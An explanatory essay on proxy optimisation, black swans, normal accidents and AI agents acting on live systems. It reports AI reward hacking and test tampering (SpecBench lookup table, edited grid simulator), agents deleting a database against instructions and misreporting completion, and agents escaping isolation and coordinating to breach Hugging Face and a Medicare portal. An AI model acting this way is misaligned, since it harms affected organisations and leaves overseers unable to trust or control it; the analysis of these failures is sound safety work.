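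The mechanism resembles highly optimized tolerance, where a hazard the designer did not list gets no protection of its own. But the mechanism here depends on attributes competing with each other. A faster program may please its users and also cost less to run, so a system could improve both for some time. The theorem describes the limit of optimisation and does not predict how soon the harm begins.

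*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imagined case that is closer to a black swan. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its goal combines few outages with good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the grid is now much more exposed to a catastrophic blackout. The attribute missing from the goal is a safety margin, which makes no visible difference on most days.

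### Correcting the goal as it goes wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study repeated human correction as a remedy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and decides whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Each new proxy should contain the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, a unit of resource spent on revenue initially yields seven times as much utility as one spent on well-being. This advantage shrinks as revenue grows and disappears once all four attributes are at 5, at which point the person should stop.

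This is guaranteed to improve on the starting point only under demanding conditions. The robot must not waste resources, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only to raise one in the proxy. Without that assumption, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks it. The person must know which attributes matter most at each point, and the robot must not hinder them from changing its goal.

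Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this with regular correction would eventually reach the best possible state. But the owner would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

### The true world and the perceived one

A system with the right goal can also fail if its picture of the world is wrong. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define black swans mathematically. They start with a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total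 reward it earns on average.

They then distinguish three versions of this process. The first is the true one. The second is the one people perceive, in which they misjudge rewards and probabilities. The third is the version they estimate from data gathered through that faulty perception. A black swan is an action in some state that meets two conditions:

- Its true reward is far worse than its perceived reward, by more than some large constant.
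- Its true probability is small but above zero, while its perceived probability is exactly zero.

These black swans can occur in a completely stable environment, and more data does not help. Lee and colleagues prove that, as observations accumulate, the estimated value of a policy approaches its perceived value. Under certain conditions, however, the gap between perceived and true value stays above a fixed minimum. For example, if a trading firm deletes every daily price move above 20% as a recording error, its program will not learn about crashes from another ten years of prices.

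The psychology behind the definition is less convincing. Lee and colleagues take their distortions from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks. Their example is a buyer who pays 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. This buyer acts as if a rare loss were more likely than it is, whereas an event is a black swan only if people treat it as impossible. People probably make both mistakes, but the example is evidence only for the first.

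Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use a simpler measure, which they call the robustness gap:

Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†).

Here V is value in the true process, π\* is the policy that is really best, and π† is the policy that looks best in the perceived process. On this account, a black swan occurs when Δ is large.

This definition leaves out rarity. A policy that performs poorly every day has a large gap without any rare event. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million units lowers the average by only 0.001 units, so the gap may be negligible. The two-part definition is closer to what people usually mean by a black swan.

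### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue that black swans are inevitable in any environment rich enough to contain severe, unlikely outcomes. They rely mainly on a theorem that, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted model whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality.

The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem shows only that a dangerous misperception is possible. Determining whether a particular system has one requires evidence about that system.

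Jin and Lee adapt the theorem from a weaker version by Lee and colleagues. In that version, with three states and two steps, the best policies in the true and distorted processes differ for some probabilities and rewards, but two different policies can still be almost equally good.

Jin and Lee also give a lower bound on the gap. It assumes that people misjudge the truly best policy by at most ε, that they misjudge the chosen policy by at least c, and that the chosen policy looks better than the truly best one by at most δ. If c is greater than δ + ε, then

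Δ ≥ c − (δ + ε).

This needs no extra assumption about whether people overrate or underrate the chosen policy, because the conditions already rule out its being much better than it looks. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and looks worth 102, while the chosen one looks worth 107. If people misjudge the chosen policy by 50, it is worth either 57 or 157. It cannot be worth 157, because no policy is worth more than 100. So it is worth 57, and the loss is 43, which equals 50 − (5 + 2).

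The bound is therefore correct, but it assumes a large initial misjudgement without showing that one exists. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a system that picks whichever plan looks best tends to pick plans whose value it overestimates, just as the highest score in the earlier example tended to contain a large error. The more plans it compares, the more chances such an error has to decide the choice.

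### Reward hacking in coding agents

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it in coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. The 30 programming tasks ranged from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents included OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models.

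Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, which the agent could run any number of times. These tests checked one feature at a time. The researchers also kept hidden tests, which combined the same features as a real user would but required nothing beyond the specification. Their measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

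In the most striking case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. At one point it wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, so further optimisation replaced a partly working compiler with one that did not work at all.

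Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Whether this counts as "reward hacking" is debatable, since a programmer who was not good enough would produce the same gap. Either way, an owner who relied on the visible tests would have badly overestimated how well the software worked.

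Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Some newer models still look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 hard coding tasks, with three attempts at each, in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, first in the project's version history and then elsewhere on the machine, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The searches were concentrated on the harder tasks and usually came after an honest effort had stalled. This is a small study by one author, and some searches of this kind are ordinary engineering, so it is better evidence that the habit exists than of how common it is.

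### Ways to limit optimisation

If the problem is that a system pursues a proxy too strongly, its owner can deliberately have it pursue the proxy less strongly. Marklund and colleagues make a theoretical case for this. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal based on outcomes will do worse than one acting at random, unless the goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. For example, a highly capable robot with the wrong goal may make large changes to the world, whereas a robot with random controls falls over and stays down.

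The amount of information needed depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the simplest theorem by Marklund and colleagues, it is at least D/p bits. D reflects how far a safe outcome is from the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. If a safe outcome is worth 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot to write down but not impossible, though Marklund and colleagues envisage far larger numbers. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, an assumption they relax only partly.

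They also prove that limited optimisation of even a proxy containing very little information can improve on the starting point, provided that some of the initially equal policies are really better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable proxy and strength of optimisation exist, but it does not give an owner a method for finding them.

One practical method is early stopping, in which the owner halts training or search before the proxy reaches its maximum. In the recommendation service example, stopping when all four attributes were at 5 would have given the best possible result. But the proxy was still rising then, so the owner would need some other measure to know when to stop. For software, hidden tests can be that measure, as long as nobody starts optimising for them too. Stopping early also means accepting an unfinished product. In the compiler run,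 the owner would have kept the genuine version, which still failed more than half the hidden tests.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, the quantiliser. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what a competent person would ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 10% causes one at most once in 100,000 decisions.

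Quantilisation closes the loophole in the KL penalty. The model in the earlier example received only a small penalty for making one kind of answer 10,000 times more common, whereas a quantiliser with q = 10% could make it at most ten times more common.

Whether caution helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 options picks at random from the 100 highest scorers instead of taking the top one. With thin-tailed errors, the expected true value falls from about 2.3 to 1.2, losing nearly half the gain. With fat-tailed errors, it rises from about 0.08 to 0.7.

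A quantiliser is also only as safe as its base distribution. It will rarely find solutions that ordinary behaviour would almost never produce, yet finding them may be the reason for using an advanced system. Its guarantee weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the system chooses each one separately with q = 10%, the sequence could become up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions avoids this, but the owner then needs a safe base distribution of whole plans.

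## Failures faster than human response

When an automated system starts to go wrong, a person who understands the problem can often stop it before it does much harm. In some systems, however, the people in charge have neither the understanding nor the time to intervene. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, however hard people try to prevent them.

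### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, including the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone, but the four interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was happening.

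Perrow calls this a "normal accident". By "normal" he means that such accidents are an inescapable result of how the system works, though he accepts that they are rare. Two properties make a system prone to them. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators do not expect. Parts can interact in this way in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, but mostly do not on an assembly line. The other is tight coupling, in which nobody can delay a step, reorder the steps or easily find a substitute for a missing part.

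Tight coupling and complex interactions are each less dangerous alone. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university has many complex interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. When a system has both properties, a failure spreads while operators are still struggling to understand it.

The combination also makes it hard to decide who should be in charge. Fast-moving failures require central control because only people at the top can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions require local control because only the operators near the equipment can work out what is happening. Perrow sees no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. Extra precautions may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new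 safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow does not think that most disasters are normal accidents. He attributes Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the Challenger shuttle disaster to large, avoidable mistakes. He also softened his view after 2000, when many computers mishandled the new date but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

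### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded by studying organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. Their main examples were American air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. They credited these records to thorough technical knowledge, constant attention to small failures, duplicate checks and letting front-line staff make decisions in an emergency. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

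*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling. He admitted that he might have inferred these properties partly from the industries' accident records, which would make the argument circular. He put aircraft in the most dangerous group, yet commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining ranks low on his chart but has historically been very dangerous. The mining example is a little unfair, since Perrow attributes most mining accidents to ordinary component failures, which his theory does not try to explain.

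Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers can improve safety without adding complexity, such as by removing a hazard or separating parts that do not need to interact. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct most mistakes in time. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. These organisations are therefore weak evidence that good staff can make a tightly coupled system safe.

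They also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely, unlike a firm that changes its software every week. The researchers selected organisations for their good records, so they could not tell whether the practices they observed had caused those records.

The sailor's authority to abort a landing works because aborting nearly always puts the aircraft in a safe state, so the sailor does not need to know much about what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, by contrast, pilots who aborted a landing have come close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A quick human check is much easier to design when stopping is safe, because the person can stop first and find the cause later.

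### How long a response can take

An intervention prevents irreversible harm only if

noticing time + deciding time + acting time < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a trading firm has $60 million in capital and a faulty program loses $2 million a minute. The firm is ruined after 30 minutes. If its staff take 20 minutes to stop the program, the firm loses $40 million but survives.

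Suppose the total loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every minute. After t minutes it is $1,000 × 2^t, which reaches $60 million after about 15.9 minutes. A response in 10 minutes limits the loss to about $1 million, but a response in 20 minutes is too late to keep it below $60 million.

| Total response time | Steady loss | Doubling loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10 million | $32,000 |
| 10 minutes | $20 million | $1 million |
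| 15 minutes | $30 million | $33 million |
| 20 minutes | $40 million | More than the firm has |

The doubling loss is harder to notice because it looks much less serious at first. If an alarm sounds when the loss reaches $1 million, staff have 29.5 minutes left in the steady case but only about 5.9 minutes in the doubling case. If they need 12 minutes to decide and act, the alarm for a doubling loss must sound at about $15,000. A threshold that low might produce false alarms on ordinary days, and staff may learn to ignore them.

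More capital does not add much time either when losses are doubling. If the firm had $600 million, the steady loss would take 300 minutes to ruin it, but the doubling loss would take only 3.3 minutes longer than before. Losses cannot double forever, because the program eventually runs out of money to spend or other systems to affect, but the damage may be irreversible by then.

### Knight Capital

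Knight Capital was an American brokerage firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, an error in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router took each customer order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

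In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

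Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and the losses began. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions immediately after the market opened. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or give automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

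They then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because Power Peg then handled incoming orders on those servers too. As at Three Mile Island, people acted on a reasonable but mistaken idea of what had gone wrong.

The router ran out of control for about 45 minutes, so Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, although its final loss depended on the prices of the shares it had to sell or buy back. At that rate, cutting the router off after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Staff could have done this without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

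### The market-access rule

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

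Knight had some checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on the orders leaving it. For example, nothing compared those orders with the ones entering it. The firm also had no overall capital limit that would automatically stop trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule had been in force for more than a year, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

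Whether the Knight failure was a normal accident is debatable. Several small faults combined unexpectedly, and the failure spread faster than people could understand it. But Perrow reserves the term mainly for cases where nobody did anything seriously wrong. The SEC says a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses, so Knight is better evidence that basic precautions matter than that accidents are inevitable.

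### The AWS outage of October 2025

Disconnecting a faulty system is less useful when other systems depend on it. Such a system failed on 19 and 20 October 2025 in the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *How AWS deals with a major outage*, from the software-engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, says the outage lasted 15 hours. Thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or ran poorly.

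AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automation that maintained addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Computers find the service through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these addresses. Another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Amazon ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that the system would keep working if one failed.

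The fault arose from an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was by then out of date.
4. The other Enactor started a routine clean-up, which deleted the old plan because it was many versions out of date.

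This removed every address for the database service in the region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it manually. All the programs were following their instructions. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar accident in which the Mars Polar Lander's software interpreted signals from its unfolding legs as a landing and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so better components would not have prevented the crash.

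The outage continued after the addresses were restored. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not renew its connections to them. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers that the attempts expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually restarted some of the machines and limited incoming requests.

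The recovery then caused automatic health checks to fail on working equipment, because Amazon's network was slow to configure newly started servers. The automation removed this equipment from service and returned it when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the health checks, which led the automation to remove still more capacity. Engineers solved this by switching off automatic removal.

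| Failure | Began | Staff detected or identified it | Remedy took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing database addresses | 11:48 p.m. | 12:38 a.m. | 2:25 a.m. |
| Overloaded server management | 2:25 a.m. | No time given | 5:28 a.m. |
| Health checks removing working equipment | 5:30 a.m. | 6:52 a.m. | 9:36 a.m. |

Engineers started investigating the missing addresses immediately but took 50 minutes to find the cause. Repairs took another 107 minutes, partly because the outage had disabled some of the internal tools they needed. Faster detection would therefore have helped less than faster repair. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that Amazon's summary does not explain why the outage took so long to resolve.

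The case supports Perrow's warning about precautions, since the first fault came from an interaction between backup copies. But it also shows the value of looser coupling, because servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. Unlike Knight's losses, most of the harm was reversible, so a slow response was damaging but not ruinous.

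Afterwards, Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Permanently running without such automation would be hard, because services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of address records. Amazon also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. This is like limiting the size of every patch in the forest model.

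### Price moves in under a second

Amazon's engineers had hours to respond and Knight's staff had minutes, but some events in share trading are over before anybody could notice them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 such events in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each was a price move of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction. In one case, a share price fell by 14% in 25 milliseconds, although this was only 22 cents.

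These events have been called black swans, but most are neither rare nor very harmful. They matter here because they happen too fast for people to intervene. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react.

Johnson and colleagues argue that markets behave differently on timescales too short for people to respond. Among events that lasted longer than a second, sizes closely fitted a power law, as price changes over longer periods usually do. The fit quickly got worse when the researchers included shorter events, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for upward spikes. They conclude that people and machines together set prices over longer periods, while machines alone set them over shorter ones.

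Their evidence for this is indirect because the data do not identify who made each trade. The match with human reaction times could be a coincidence. The sample of longer events is also much smaller, which makes it harder to reject a power law even if it is wrong. The researchers say other statistical measures show the same change, but they also invite other explanations.

### Too many traders with the same strategy

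Johnson and colleagues use a model of crowding to explain why machines might cause sudden price moves. The model has N traders, who may be people or programs. Each trader has a few strategies for responding to recent price moves and uses whichever has worked best lately. If traders look at the last m moves, there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. The number of strategies per trader is therefore

η = 2^(m+1)/N.

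When η is above 1, few traders share a strategy and their orders largely cancel out, so typical price swings grow roughly with √N. When η is below 1, groups of traders use the same strategy and buy or sell together, so price swings grow in proportion to N.

If 1,000 traders look at the last ten moves, there are 2,048 strategies, or about two for each trader. If they look at only the last three, there are 16 strategies, each shared by about 60 traders on average. By the model's formulas, this shorter memory increases the typical price swing from about 23 units to between 144 and 204, because more traders act at once, even though none has become more reckless.

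The researchers associate machines with low values of η because a very fast trading program has to be simple and cannot consult much past information. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many strategies real programs used. Firms might also have good reasons to make their programs different from their competitors'.

If crowding is the problem, adding different strategies should help. In the model, adding traders with random strategies reduces the size of a crash by a factor of up to 1.4, and adding traders whose strategies oppose the most popular ones reduces it about tenfold. With knowledge of how traders are distributed among the possible strategies, a few carefully chosen additions can avoid the crash completely. The better remedies require more knowledge of other traders' strategies, which competing firms have reason to keep secret. The added traders would also have to be programs,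 since a person could not respond in time.

### Did machines cause these events?

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) offer a different explanation in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on 28 January. They attribute that month's surge to a short squeeze, in which rising prices force investors who have bet against a share to buy it. Without those 444 events, the total would have roughly doubled instead of nearly tripling.

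They think the likelier cause is thin liquidity, meaning too few offers to buy or sell near the current price. If the cheapest offer to sell a share is at $100 and the next is at $101, a small purchase that uses up the first offer can raise the price by 1%. Gaps like this appear when traders cancel their offers.

Several findings support this explanation. The gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers tended to widen before an event. Larger price jumps tended to involve less trading, which suggests that big orders were often not needed to cause them. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when offers are building up or disappearing. The patterns were similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, even though trading became more automated over that period.

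From this, Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether people or machines are trading, because both can cancel offers and place orders that move the price. This goes further than their evidence. They lacked complete records of offers and do not rule out other causes. Fast trading programs were already common in 2007, so their comparison includes no period without them. They also cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. If programs make most of the offers, they probably make many of the cancellations too, and thin liquidity may be one way machines contribute to these events.

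The evidence shows that prices can move sharply before anyone can respond, which would be a problem for human checks even if a person's order started the move. It does not show that competition among machines created a new kind of market at timescales below one second. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, though programs with opposing strategies might help under either explanation, since they would buy when others were selling. But they would have to keep trading during a crash, when their owners would have the strongest reason to switch them off.

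## AI agents acting on live systems

A language-model agent usually works much more slowly than a trading program, so a person watching could often stop it in time. But agents can run for hours or days on systems that hold real data, often with nobody watching, and in some recent incidents people learnt what had happened only weeks later. The original error was often ordinary, such as ignoring an instruction or attempting an impossible task. It did more harm when the agent had broad permissions, took many steps without review or could share information with other agents, and when people noticed it late.

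### Broad permissions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

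Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the database, so nothing in the system blocked the deletion. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was also unenforced. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave six AI agents broad permissions to see what would go wrong. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email and long-term memory, could use its tools without restriction, and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, sometimes in good faith and sometimes trying to break them.

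The paper presents eleven case studies in which, among other things, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent, trying to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A supervisor who relied on their reports would have missed these failures. The paper describes five further cases, including some in which the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge emails.

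The eleven case studies can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The agents also acted less independently than their permissions allowed. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act alone. The study is therefore better evidence about broad permissions than about long unattended runs.

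### Many steps and many copies

Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step. If the steps are independent, it has about a 10% chance of taking at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps. A review every 100 steps would limit how much the agent could build on a mistake before somebody saw it, though the chance of a harmful action at each step would stay the same.

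Sharing information between agents can make a failure much larger. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way past its limits. There is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, but the average number that succeed is 1.2, and the chance that hundreds succeed is practically zero. If the first to succeed tells all the others and they follow, there is about a 70% chance that all 1,200 get past their limits, and the average rises to about 840.

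In a similar incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got past both limits. OpenAI's incident report says that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

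In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Together, the agents did things that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

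The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve, which is a form of reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got their answers. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

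Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information from their report. Because there were more than 1,000 very long transcripts, they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents were often unreliable, so the investigators' counts are best read as estimates.

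### Late detection

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of a shared service. Staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by a new route.

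This brief stop fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents still had impossible tasks and tended to look for ways around them. The incident responders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI investigated a separate alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

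An earlier incident in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

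Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

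The portal remained online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, whereas the agency took five to six days to act. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but should have reported the breach much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems failed to detect it.

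The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded faster to an incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a person who could approve it, but the project's maintainer refused.

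This refusal is the clearest success for an approval gate in any of these incidents. AISI warns, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, but its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the fourth day of the activity, and staff then ended every run within an hour.

| Incident | Date of action | Date noticed | Scale | Who noticed | What stopped it |
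|---|---|---|---|---|---|
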